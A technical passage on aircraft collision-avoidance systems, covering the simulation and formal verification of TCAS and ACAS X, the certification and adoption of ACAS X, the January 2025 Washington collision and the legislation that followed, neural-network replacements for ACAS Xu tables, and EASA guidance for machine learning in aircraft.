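The main measure of safety in these simulations is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it. For example, if a set of encounters produces 1,000 NMACs when neither aircraft has a collision-avoidance system and 125 when one aircraft has TCAS, the risk ratio is 125/1,000, or 0.125.

That is close to the result of simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, in which TCAS reduced the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) when one aircraft was equipped. When both aircraft were equipped and both crews responded, the factor was about 62, a risk ratio of 0.016, or 16 NMACs instead of 1,000.

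The system may have caused some of the remaining NMACs by steering an aircraft towards another that would have passed safely. A risk ratio below 1 shows only that the system prevents more NMACs than it causes. Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision at less than one in ten, so the risk ratio measures the reduction in collisions only if that chance is about the same with the system as without it.

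### Searching for rare failures

The simplest way to estimate the probability of an NMAC is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the computer draws encounters at random from the model and counts how many end in an NMAC. If the true probability is one in a billion, this takes billions of encounters. Importance sampling needs far fewer because engineers draw dangerous encounters more often than the model would. They correct for this by weighting each result by the encounter's probability under the model divided by its probability under the altered sampling.

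For example, suppose one in 1,000 encounters in the model is a close pass, and the engineers raise that share to half. Each close pass then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 10,000 runs produce 50 NMACs, all in close passes, the estimated probability of an NMAC is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, only about one in ten batches of 10,000 runs would have contained an NMAC.

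The method works well only if the engineers sample the right encounters. If the system fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another, but the altered sampling almost never produces that situation, the estimate will probably be too low. The cross-entropy method reduces this problem by sampling in several rounds and using the results of each round to adjust the next.

Engineers also want to know how the system fails. In a stress test they can set vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances to extreme values, but they can't list every difficult combination by hand. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for these combinations. The learning algorithm controls the simulated surroundings, such as the intruder's movements, and receives a higher reward for producing an NMAC through a more likely sequence of events. A failure that requires three independent manoeuvres,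 each with a probability of one in 20, has a probability of one in 8,000, so it matters more than a failure that requires a single one-in-a-million manoeuvre. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the first uses of the technique, which researchers have since applied to self-driving cars and language models. The technique can find failures, but it cannot prove that there are none.

During the 15 months of tuning, the team alternated between running such simulations and changing the logic. Good results on the encounters used for tuning are weaker evidence than good results on traffic from elsewhere, because tuning may fit the logic to the quirks of one model. EUROCONTROL's tests help address this, but its model is adapted from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's US model, so a mistake in their shared structure could affect both.

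### Flight tests

The ACAS Xa team also flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of tests. Pilots had to keep the aircraft safely apart, which ruled out the most dangerous geometries. The team used the flights to check and correct the simulation tools, hear what pilots thought of the alerts and find faults in performance. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample of real ones, having no NMACs would only have shown that the NMAC rate was below about 1%.

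ACAS Xa then flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation. Such trials test whether alerts are acceptable in everyday, unscripted flying. The evaluation showed that the traffic advisory logic needed updating and that the trackers, which estimate other aircraft's positions, needed adjustment. A similar trial of TCAS decades earlier had led engineers to raise the height below which the system stops alerting.

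### ACAS Xa against TCAS in European traffic

EUROCONTROL compared a revised version of ACAS Xa with TCAS II Version 7.1 on encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. When the simulated pilots followed their advisories, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% greater, depending on whether the intruder had ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position. When one pilot did not follow the advisory, the gain was about 47%. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories. The safety percentages are gains relative to TCAS on European traffic, so they are not comparable with the risk ratios of 0.125 and 0.016.

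TCAS was more effective than ACAS Xa when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and were flying between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, although both systems performed very well. EUROCONTROL puts this difference at about a tenth of the overall benefit of ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa issued an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from not issuing one.

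Pilots may also have less time to prepare for a resolution advisory. In encounters where only one aircraft was equipped, ACAS Xa failed 104 times to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before the resolution advisory, compared with 71 times for TCAS. EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable for European operations, but recommended that pilot training material cover these late warnings and very close encounters without an advisory.

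The simulations covered thirty billion hours, far more than any flight trial could, but they represent only traffic that resembles the model and pilots who either respond in a standard way or do not respond at all. EUROCONTROL did not model future traffic explicitly, and recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service to catch risks that the simulations had missed.

### Proofs about the advice

Formal verification can cover every encounter within a set of assumptions, whereas simulation covers only the encounters that engineers run. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues applied formal verification to a version of ACAS X that was still in development. A hybrid system combines discrete decisions, such as a change of advisory, with continuous motion.

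The logic table was too large to verify directly, because interpolation between its grid points creates about 29 million regions in five dimensions. Instead, the team worked out a "safe region" for each advisory, which contains all the positions and speeds from which following that advisory prevents every possible NMAC. They could then compare these regions with the table's advice.

The proof assumes that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and that the intruder's vertical speed stays the same. It also assumes that the pilot complies with a first advisory within five seconds and accelerates towards the advised vertical rate at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more. For a later, stronger advisory, the limits are three seconds and a third of the acceleration of gravity.

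A simpler version, in which the pilot reacts immediately, shows how the calculation works. Suppose two level aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A quarter of gravity is about 8.05 feet per second squared, so the pilot reaches the advised rate in about three seconds. From then on, the minimum height gained after t seconds is

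25t − 25²/(2 × 8.05) = 25t − 39 feet.

The aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain the 100 feet that would prevent an NMAC. If the two aircraft are closing at 800 knots, or 1,350 feet per second, they cover about 7,500 feet in that time. An NMAC also requires them to be within 500 feet horizontally, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts more than about 8,000 feet away. A delayed response shrinks the safe region, because the aircraft may start moving the wrong way before the pilot reacts.

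Jeannin and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera, a program for proving theorems about hybrid systems. Their main theorem also covers changes of advisory. Under their assumptions, no near mid-air collision (NMAC) can occur if each new advisory is safe from the position in which the system issues it. But when they compared their safe regions with the advice ACAS X gives, they found cases where the two conflicted.

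Such a case disproves the claim that the advice is always safe, but it may not be a fault in the table. The theorem rules out an advisory if even one permitted flight path leads to an NMAC, however unlikely that path is, whereas ACAS X minimises an average cost. In some situations no advisory is completely safe, and the best choice is the least dangerous one. The comparison is still useful because it identifies specific situations for engineers to examine, without relying on the encounter model.

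Conversely, an advisory inside its guaranteed safe region can still fail if the intruder climbs, descends or turns unexpectedly. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, the Tupolev went from level flight into a descent during the encounter, a movement that the proof's assumptions exclude.

### The standard and the approval

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which write standards for aviation equipment, jointly published the requirements for ACAS Xa. Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The design team reported its safety and alerting results to these committees throughout development, and other organisations often did their own evaluations. The current US document is DO-385A, and the European equivalent is EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023). The standard gives the logic as working code in the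 programming language Julia, whereas the TCAS standard gives it in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

The FAA approves equipment built to the standard through Technical Standard Order C219. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, sets out how the order classifies failures:

| Failure | Meaning | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect resolution advisory | The system gives the wrong instruction | Hazardous |
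| Missing resolution advisory | The instruction is late or absent when there is a threat | Hazardous |
| False resolution advisory | The system gives an instruction when there is no threat | Major |

Software must meet level B of DO-178C if it could cause an incorrect advisory, or cause an advisory to be missed without warning the crew. The FAA accepts a higher probability of these failures than it usually does for hazardous failures, because pilots also look out for other aircraft and controllers separate traffic. However, it does not allow manufacturers to use those safeguards to downgrade the failures to "minor".

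An accident over Brazil in 2006 influenced these rules. The transponder and TCAS on an Embraer business jet were not working, and the crew did not realise. As a result, neither the jet nor an approaching Boeing 737 received an advisory before they collided head-on, and everyone on the Boeing died. Maggard reports that some applicants still wrongly classified an unannounced loss of TCAS as minor, or as having no safety effect.

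For the manufacturer, most of this is conventional certification. Level B tests can show that the software reads the table correctly, but not that the numbers in the table lead to good advice. A test could also run all the code while reading only a small part of the table. The evidence that the advice is good comes from the simulations and flight tests, which the committees reviewed before they published the standard. Because all manufacturers use the same table, a mistake in it would affect every equipped aircraft, including both aircraft in the same encounter.

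Adoption was slow after approval. The US order took effect in February 2020, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, added ACAS X to its standards through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, which became applicable in November 2022. But Maggard reported in September 2023 that no manufacturer had applied for approval under the US order, although the FAA had stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II in March 2022. European rules still required TCAS II Version 7.1 and did not allow ACAS Xa. Minutes from RTCA (2023) record that the European regulator had asked for a revised standard so that its planned rules could refer to a clean text. The revised standard was DO-385A, and the FAA was preparing a matching order, C219a.

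### When crews do not follow the advice

Because ACAS Xa was so slow to enter service, most of what is known about pilots and resolution advisories comes from TCAS. The low risk ratio of 0.016 assumes that both crews respond. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose each crew follows its advisory with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and a crew that does not respond is equivalent to an aircraft without TCAS. Both crews respond in 81% of encounters, one does in 18% and neither does in 1%. The average risk ratio is then

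0.81 × 0.016 + 0.18 × 0.125 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.045,

which is almost three times as high. If the probability of responding falls to 0.8, the risk ratio rises to 0.09.

Even this may be too optimistic. An aircraft whose crew ignores an advisory can still send a coordination message that limits the advisories available to the other aircraft. A crew that manoeuvres against the advisory, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen, can do more harm than one that does nothing.

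Procedures now give a resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction. Once controllers know an aircraft is responding to an advisory, they must stop giving it instructions to separate it from other traffic. These rules remove the conflict the Tupolev's crew faced, if pilots follow them under pressure and controllers learn of the advisory in time. The FAA still describes TCAS as a supplement to the pilot, who has the main responsibility for avoiding a collision.

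EUROCONTROL's 47% gain when one pilot does not comply suggests that ACAS Xa handles non-compliance better than TCAS. Its lower alert rate might also improve compliance, but the simulations cannot test this because their pilot models do not change with experience. Flight records could show whether compliance improves. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue a resolution advisory, and an FAA programme collects these messages with radar data on the surrounding traffic. The programme's findings on TCAS helped the designers of ACAS X to reduce unwanted alerts.

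### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that it was the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in nine years, and that TCAS performed as intended.

The jet was close to landing, and the aircraft met at a height of roughly 300 feet. TCAS can warn of traffic at that height, but it does not issue resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. An instruction to descend could lead a pilot to hit the ground, and alerts in the dense traffic around a runway could disrupt many normal landings. A pilot at 300 feet therefore has to rely on the controller, the traffic display and the view from the window. A better logic table alone would not solve this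 problem, because the designers must also decide how low the system may give instructions.

Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to develop ACAS Xr, which would bring collision avoidance to helicopters. The political debate has focused on ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008. Supporters of a requirement cited the NTSB's conclusion that ADS-B In could have warned the crews earlier.

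ADS-B In depends on other aircraft broadcasting their positions. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the Black Hawk was flying without ADS-B Out that night because of security concerns, although it was on a training flight. A receiver on the jet could have shown the helicopter only if a ground station had relayed its position from radar. A receiver on the helicopter could have picked up the jet directly, so the airline pilots' union wants military aircraft to carry both the transmitter and the receiver.

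The ROTOR Act, one of two bills Congress has considered, would require ADS-B In in certain airspace. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that its fast-track procedure required. AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports that opponents objected that the bill addressed only one of the NTSB's major recommendations and tied aviation to a single technology. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support days before the vote, citing cost and security.

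The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10 in April. It would also require ADS-B In but let private pilots use portable units. According to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026), the bill supports fitting airliners with next-generation collision-avoidance systems in future. Most military aircraft would need collision-prevention technology by 2031, with exceptions for fighters, bombers and drones. The NTSB had criticised an earlier draft but said the amended bill would address its recommendations once agencies carried out the required actions. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* quotes victims' families who objected that the technologies the bill relies on were not ready for the market and could take years to become widely available.

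On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle. Under the deal, aircraft with ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In, according to Walsh (2026) in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports that the rules for military aircraft were still unsettled in December and that the Army had postponed its plan to resume training flights near DCA.

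## Replacing the ACAS Xu table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large unmanned aircraft, needs a seven-variable table, called the horizontal table, for its advice on turns. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw output of the optimisation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the table by a factor of about 180, it exceeds 2 gigabytes and needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory to run. The paper's example of current avionics hardware, a flight management computer from GE Aerospace, has 512 megabytes.

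ACAS Xa has already flown in trials, and an early research version of the vertical table took up only about 300 megabytes, so Christensen and colleagues' conclusion that ACAS X cannot run on current avionics is too broad. The main difficulty is the horizontal table. Manufacturers could install more memory, but new hardware needs its own certification. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the table with neural networks that compute roughly the same numbers.

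When neural networks replace the table, the advice comes from a learned component, because an algorithm fits the networks to data, in this case the table's entries.

### The research networks

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), by Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, described replacing the table with neural networks. The networks that most later researchers have studied come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. There are 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It produces a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest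 score.

Each network has 300 artificial neurons in six layers. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total to the next layer. Each network has about 13,300 weights and constants, so the 45 networks together have about 600,000. At four bytes each, these take up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space the thinned table needs.

These networks are research prototypes, not the logic in the published ACAS Xu standard. They have mainly been used as a test case for proving properties of neural networks, because a network that closely imitates the table may still give the wrong advice. In one encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated, the costs of the two best options differed by only 0.001, so an error of 0.002 in either could have reversed the choice. Average accuracy does not show where such errors occur.

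### How a proof about a network works

The neurons in these networks use a rule called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron passes on its total unchanged if it is positive and passes on zero if it is negative. Without this step, the network would reduce to one weighted sum of its inputs, which could not represent a table where the advice changes abruptly.

A property of a network is a condition that its outputs must meet for every input in a given range. A program called a verifier checks the property by searching for a counterexample, an input in the range whose outputs break the condition. The property is false if the verifier finds a counterexample and true if it proves that none exists.

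A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Let x be the intruder's bearing on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). One neuron computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. The property to check is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The fastest check tracks only the range of each quantity. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove that y never exceeds 1. This range is too wide because the two neurons cannot both be large at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second neuron gives 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. This proves the property. A stricter property, that y never exceeds 0.8, is false because x = 0.9 gives y = 0.9.

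Once the verifier has determined which case applies to each ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers solve quickly. But each undetermined ReLU doubles the number of possible combinations, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

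The same paper, *Reluplex*, presented a verifier that postpones the splitting. It starts with the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, and at first ignores the ReLU rule. It then corrects the neurons whose values break the rule, one at a time, and splits only on those it has to correct repeatedly. Many neurons need no split because their total is always positive or always negative within the range of inputs being checked.

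### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The Reluplex team wrote ten properties for the 45 networks. The third applies when all of the following are true:

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away
- its bearing is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is within about 2.4 degrees of head-on
- the network's own aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or faster
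- the intruder is flying at 960 feet per second or faster.

When a fast aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft using the network, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, because the network advises the option that scores lowest. The team used Reluplex to prove this for 42 of the networks. The other three apply when there is no current advisory and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least a minute. The team had exempted them because "clear of conflict" can be the right advice in those conditions.

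The property is weaker than it seems. The two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in under a second, and no turn could separate them in that time. The proof rules out an absurd output at the last moment, but it doesn't show that the network would have issued a warning early enough.

Reluplex proved most of the ten properties on the networks where the team tried them, but it refuted two. On most networks, it found cases where "clear of conflict" had the worst score of the five advisories even though the intruder was far away and much slower. It also found a case where a network with a weak left turn in force, and plenty of vertical separation, neither continued that turn nor ended it. It timed out on another property. Christensen and colleagues overstate the result when they write that Reluplex proved a set of ten properties.

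### The verification competition of 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 programs performed on a large collection of verification problems. The ACAS Xu set uses the original ten properties. The first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. Each program had 116 seconds per instance.

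Three programs solved all 186 instances, proving that the property held in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. One of them, PyRAT, took between one and three seconds for each of the first 45 instances in the published results. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. Not all 47 counterexamples indicate faults in the networks, because the competition also tests the third property on the three networks that the Reluplex team had exempted.

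Someone who relies on such a proof must also trust the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues note that the organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. When programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, which the organisers then run through the network. This check exposes a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. Agate received penalties on 46 of the ACAS Xu instances, ACT on three and nnenum on one. Agate's developer attributes its penalties to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

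SobolBox reported that the property held in 115 of the instances and received no penalty. These answers are not proofs, because the program samples inputs and looks for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Vibecheck, another of the three programs with a perfect score, was developed over two months with an AI coding tool. Its score is good evidence that it works, but an aviation authority would want more before accepting a proof in place of tests. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

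Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but every processor rounds its results. The organisers checked counterexamples with fixed software versions to make their decisions repeatable, but they acknowledge that this cannot settle cases extremely close to a limit. An aircraft's processor might also round differently from the computers used for these checks.

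The ACAS Xu networks are also small. The best program solved 38 of 60 instances on larger image classifiers, a set the proposer selected to include hard ones. The ten properties cover only a small part of what a collision-avoidance network should do. The 2026 competition added 50 "monotonic" instances for ACAS Xu. A monotonic output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four programs found counterexamples to all 50 instances, but the organisers had not yet published a description of the set, so it is unclear whether the failures matter for safety.

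Sensors are noisy, and a yes-or-no answer over a fixed range of inputs does not account for how likely each input is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a property holds when measurement errors follow a normal distribution. The program divides the inputs into boxes and uses a verifier to label each one safe, unsafe or undecided. The program then repeatedly divides the undecided box with the highest probability. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.97, the unsafe ones 0.01 and the undecided ones 0.02, the probability that the property holds is between 0.97 and 0.99. Li and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu networks, among others. The bounds depend on the noise model being accurate, and they still describe the advice only at a single moment.

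### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A network could pass such checks and still fail to keep the aircraft apart. For example, it could satisfy a rule against reporting "clear of conflict" by alternating between weak left and weak right, while the aircraft continued almost straight ahead. Researchers call a proof about single outputs open-loop. A closed-loop proof also models how the aircraft move and covers the whole encounter.

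Julian and Kochenderfer produced closed-loop proofs in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They divided the possible situations into small cells and used verifiers to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. Starting from the cells where an encounter could begin, they calculated every cell the aircraft could reach in the next time step under any of those advisories, and repeated this until the encounter was over. If none of the cells reached contains a near mid-air collision (NMAC), no encounter that meets the assumptions can end in one.

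They tested the method on two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, whose designs draw on early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. They proved both safe for aircraft whose movements stay within set limits. When they relaxed the limits, the method found encounters that might be unsafe. They could restore the guarantee by changing the penalties used to choose advisories, for instance by lowering the penalty for alerting, but this generally leads to more alerts.

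The limits matter because small uncertainties grow quickly. If an intruder can accelerate up or down at 3 feet per second squared, it could be 150 feet above or below its expected altitude after 10 seconds, and 600 feet after 20. Both distances exceed the 100-foot vertical threshold for an NMAC. The method also treats every position in a reached cell as possible, even if the aircraft could enter only one corner, and these overestimates accumulate. A proof may therefore fail because of the approximation rather than a real danger.

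Jeannin and colleagues' proofs about the ACAS X table also depended on limits to how the aircraft move. In a 2023 comparison of methods for verifying collision-avoidance networks, cited by Christensen and colleagues, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues found no tool that could both reach an answer in every case and handle large problems.

### Storing the cases that the network gets wrong

None of these proofs shows that a network gives the same advice as the table it replaces. Christensen and colleagues deal with this by adding a "safety net", a list of corrections. The table has a finite number of grid points, so a computer can run the network on every one and compare its advice with the table's. Where they differ, it stores the table's advisory in the list. In flight, the system would check the list first and run the network only if the list had no entry for the current state.

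The researchers tested the networks on the same grid points they used to train them. This is acceptable because the networks are meant to memorise the table, and there are no other grid points to test. It would normally be a serious mistake, because a model can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones.

Safety nets were built for both HCAS and VCAS. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories. VCAS has nine, one for each previous advisory. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), which are about 5% larger than megabytes.

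| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Total grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections to store (calculated) | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

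The vertical networks disagree with the table at 2.23% of 36.5 million points, so the system needs about 814,000 corrections, which make up more than 99% of its size. The researchers' tuning runs had suggested that the vertical networks would have a much smaller share of errors than the horizontal ones. The researchers do not explain the difference, although a few poor networks could have worsened the vertical average.

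The present software also uses about 280 bytes to store each vertical correction in the list, but only 17 are needed: four for each of the four inputs and one for the advisory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing each correction in 17 bytes would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

The researchers compare their results with the 4-gigabyte requirement for ACAS Xu and report that the horizontal system is almost a thousand times smaller and the vertical one nearly 20 times smaller. But ACAS Xu is a much larger system, so a fairer comparison is with other ways of storing the same advice for HCAS and VCAS. By that measure, the networks save little or no storage at this scale. A plain array with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, both smaller than the safety nets as built. Packing two vertical advisories into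 each byte would reduce the 35 MiB to about 17, roughly the size the researchers hope to reach.

Compression would be more useful for the full systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion states for each network, because the aircraft's speeds would vary. Forty such networks would cover 48 billion states, and storing one byte for each state would take 48 gigabytes. If the networks again agreed with the table at 99.65% of the points, about 168 million corrections would remain. Each correction would take 21 bytes, to allow for the two speeds, so together they would need 3.5 gigabytes, about seven times the memory of the GE computer. The actual agreement could be higher or lower, and the researchers warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a certified system.

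The networks also omit scores that ACAS X uses. The team trained them to output only the best advisory, which reduced the typical number of corrections by a factor of ten or more compared with learning every score. The researchers argue that this changes nothing at the grid points, since the system issues only the best advisory. However, ACAS X needs all the scores to allow for uncertain positions, extra penalties and several intruders, so a practical version of the networks would need another way to do these calculations.

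### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe their system's output as "100% correct" across the discretised input space, which means at the points of the grid. An aircraft is almost always between these points. There, ACAS X averages the scores of the surrounding points, but the safety net gives the advice for the nearest point.

The two methods can give different results between grid points, even when both are "correct" at the grid points themselves. Suppose the table has grid points at altitude differences of 800 and 900 feet. At 800 feet, the cost is 0.2 for a climb and 0.3 for no advisory. At 900 feet, it is 0.4 for a climb and 0.1 for no advisory. If the actual difference is 840 feet, a weighted average gives 0.28 for a climb and 0.22 for no advisory, so the table would issue no advisory. The safety net would use the point at 800 feet and advise a climb.

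This matters because the horizontal grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, so the nearest point can be 4.5 degrees from the true bearing. At a distance of 15,000 feet, that error places the intruder about 1,200 feet to the side of its true position, more than twice the 500 feet that define an NMAC. The error shrinks as the aircraft approach each other, but by then there is less time to turn.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Mathieu Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net that covers the space between the table's grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team divided the input space into boxes bounded by the grid points. For each box, verifiers checked whether every advisory the network could give in it was consistent with the table. If they could not confirm this, the system stored the table's entries for that box. Because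 the check covers the whole box, it does not depend on treating the aircraft as if it were at a grid point.

However, that proof covers a much narrower set of encounters. The team verified 304,000 boxes, but only with the time variable at 0 seconds and the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. In the two best designs, the networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes, and the corrections took up less than 0.2 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues include all the time values in their grid, but they check only individual points and leave continuous ranges for future work.

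HCAS and VCAS also leave out much of the real systems. Both aircraft in HCAS always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, whereas the ACAS Xu standard allows speeds up to 600 knots. HCAS ignores altitude and cannot combine turns with climbs. VCAS covers vertical rates only up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard. Neither models coordination between two equipped aircraft. A perfect match on these grids therefore demonstrates the method but does not provide evidence about ACAS Xu.

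Even a perfect match with the full table would show only that the network gives the same advice. If a mistake in the table's model leads it to advise a turn towards the intruder, the safety net reproduces that advice. It would also preserve any conflicts like those that Jeannin and colleagues found between the table's advice and their proofs. The encounter simulations and flight tests used to support the table would still be necessary, and changing from averaging to nearest points would require new simulations.

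### The European objectives

A safety net simplifies the argument for approval because it gives the network an exact specification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published objectives for machine learning in aircraft, and Christensen and colleagues explain how their system would meet some of them. The table below lists their main arguments and the remaining questions.

| EASA objective | What the applicant must show | Argument from the safety net | Open question |
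|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Numerical limits on how much worse the model does on new inputs | The test covers every grid point, so no grid point is new | Advice between grid points |
| LM-10 and IMP-11 | That the trained model, and the version built into the system, meet the requirements | The table is the requirement, and the test compares every entry | Whether the table's advice is safe |
| LM-12 | Stable behaviour throughout the operational design domain | The grid includes the extremes and unusual combinations | Sudden changes where the nearest grid point changes |
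| LM-13 | Robust behaviour in adverse conditions | Range checks can detect inputs outside the domain | Measurement errors inside the domain |

A computer can check a neural network's output against every entry in a finite table, so no statistical estimate is necessary. This is useful because statistical theory, as EASA acknowledges, usually gives error limits too loose to be informative for large networks, unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. The check works only because the correct output is already known for every grid point, and no such table exists for photographs of the retina.

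The mapping is the researchers' own argument, not a decision by EASA. In June 2026 the agency proposed a new version of its guidance, which splits LM-04 into one objective for limits set before testing and another for limits confirmed afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that the exhaustive check satisfies the second objective, but they accept that for large networks, statistical limits are still too loose to satisfy the first.

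A manufacturer would also need to repeat the comparison with the final software on the aircraft's own processor. The researchers trained and timed their system on a powerful workstation. If two advisories have almost equal scores, a different processor could round the scores differently and select the other advisory, at a point for which the list has no correction. A much slower processor could still finish in time, because the workstation found an advisory in less than a tenth of a millisecond and the system has a full second.

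## The European aviation regulator's scheme for learned systems

A camera system that looks for other aircraft can't be checked against a table of correct answers, as the collision-avoidance networks can, because there are too many possible images. EASA has been working on rules for learned components since February 2020, when it published its first plan for artificial intelligence. EASA sorts systems by how much they leave to people, then asks the developer for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training and the trained model.

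### Four levels of AI

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. A camera that detects other aircraft could belong to any of them, depending on how people use its output:

| Level | EASA's description | Example with a traffic camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Counting aircraft in recorded video for statistics |
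| 1 | Assists a person | Showing nearby aircraft to the pilot, who decides what to do |
| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Starting a turn that the pilot can cancel |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Steering a drone away from traffic with nobody watching |

EASA publishes its technical guidance as a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, including what EASA calls human-AI teaming. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3. According to EASA (2026), the proposal also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and facts. The agency accepted comments until 12 August.

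EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk as well as on how much people rely on the system, because these levels do not measure danger. A resolution advisory, for example, only assists the pilot, yet the FAA classifies an incorrect one as a hazardous failure.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through the tests. Between 2019 and 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, added a second V for the data and the training, which turned the drawing into a W. The steps are:

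| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | States the task, the required performance and the operational design domain |
| Data management | Collects and labels data, then divides them into training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Chooses the types of model to try, the measures of error and the training tools |
| Training | Trains candidate models and compares them on the validation set |
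| Learning process verification | Measures the errors of the chosen model on the test set |
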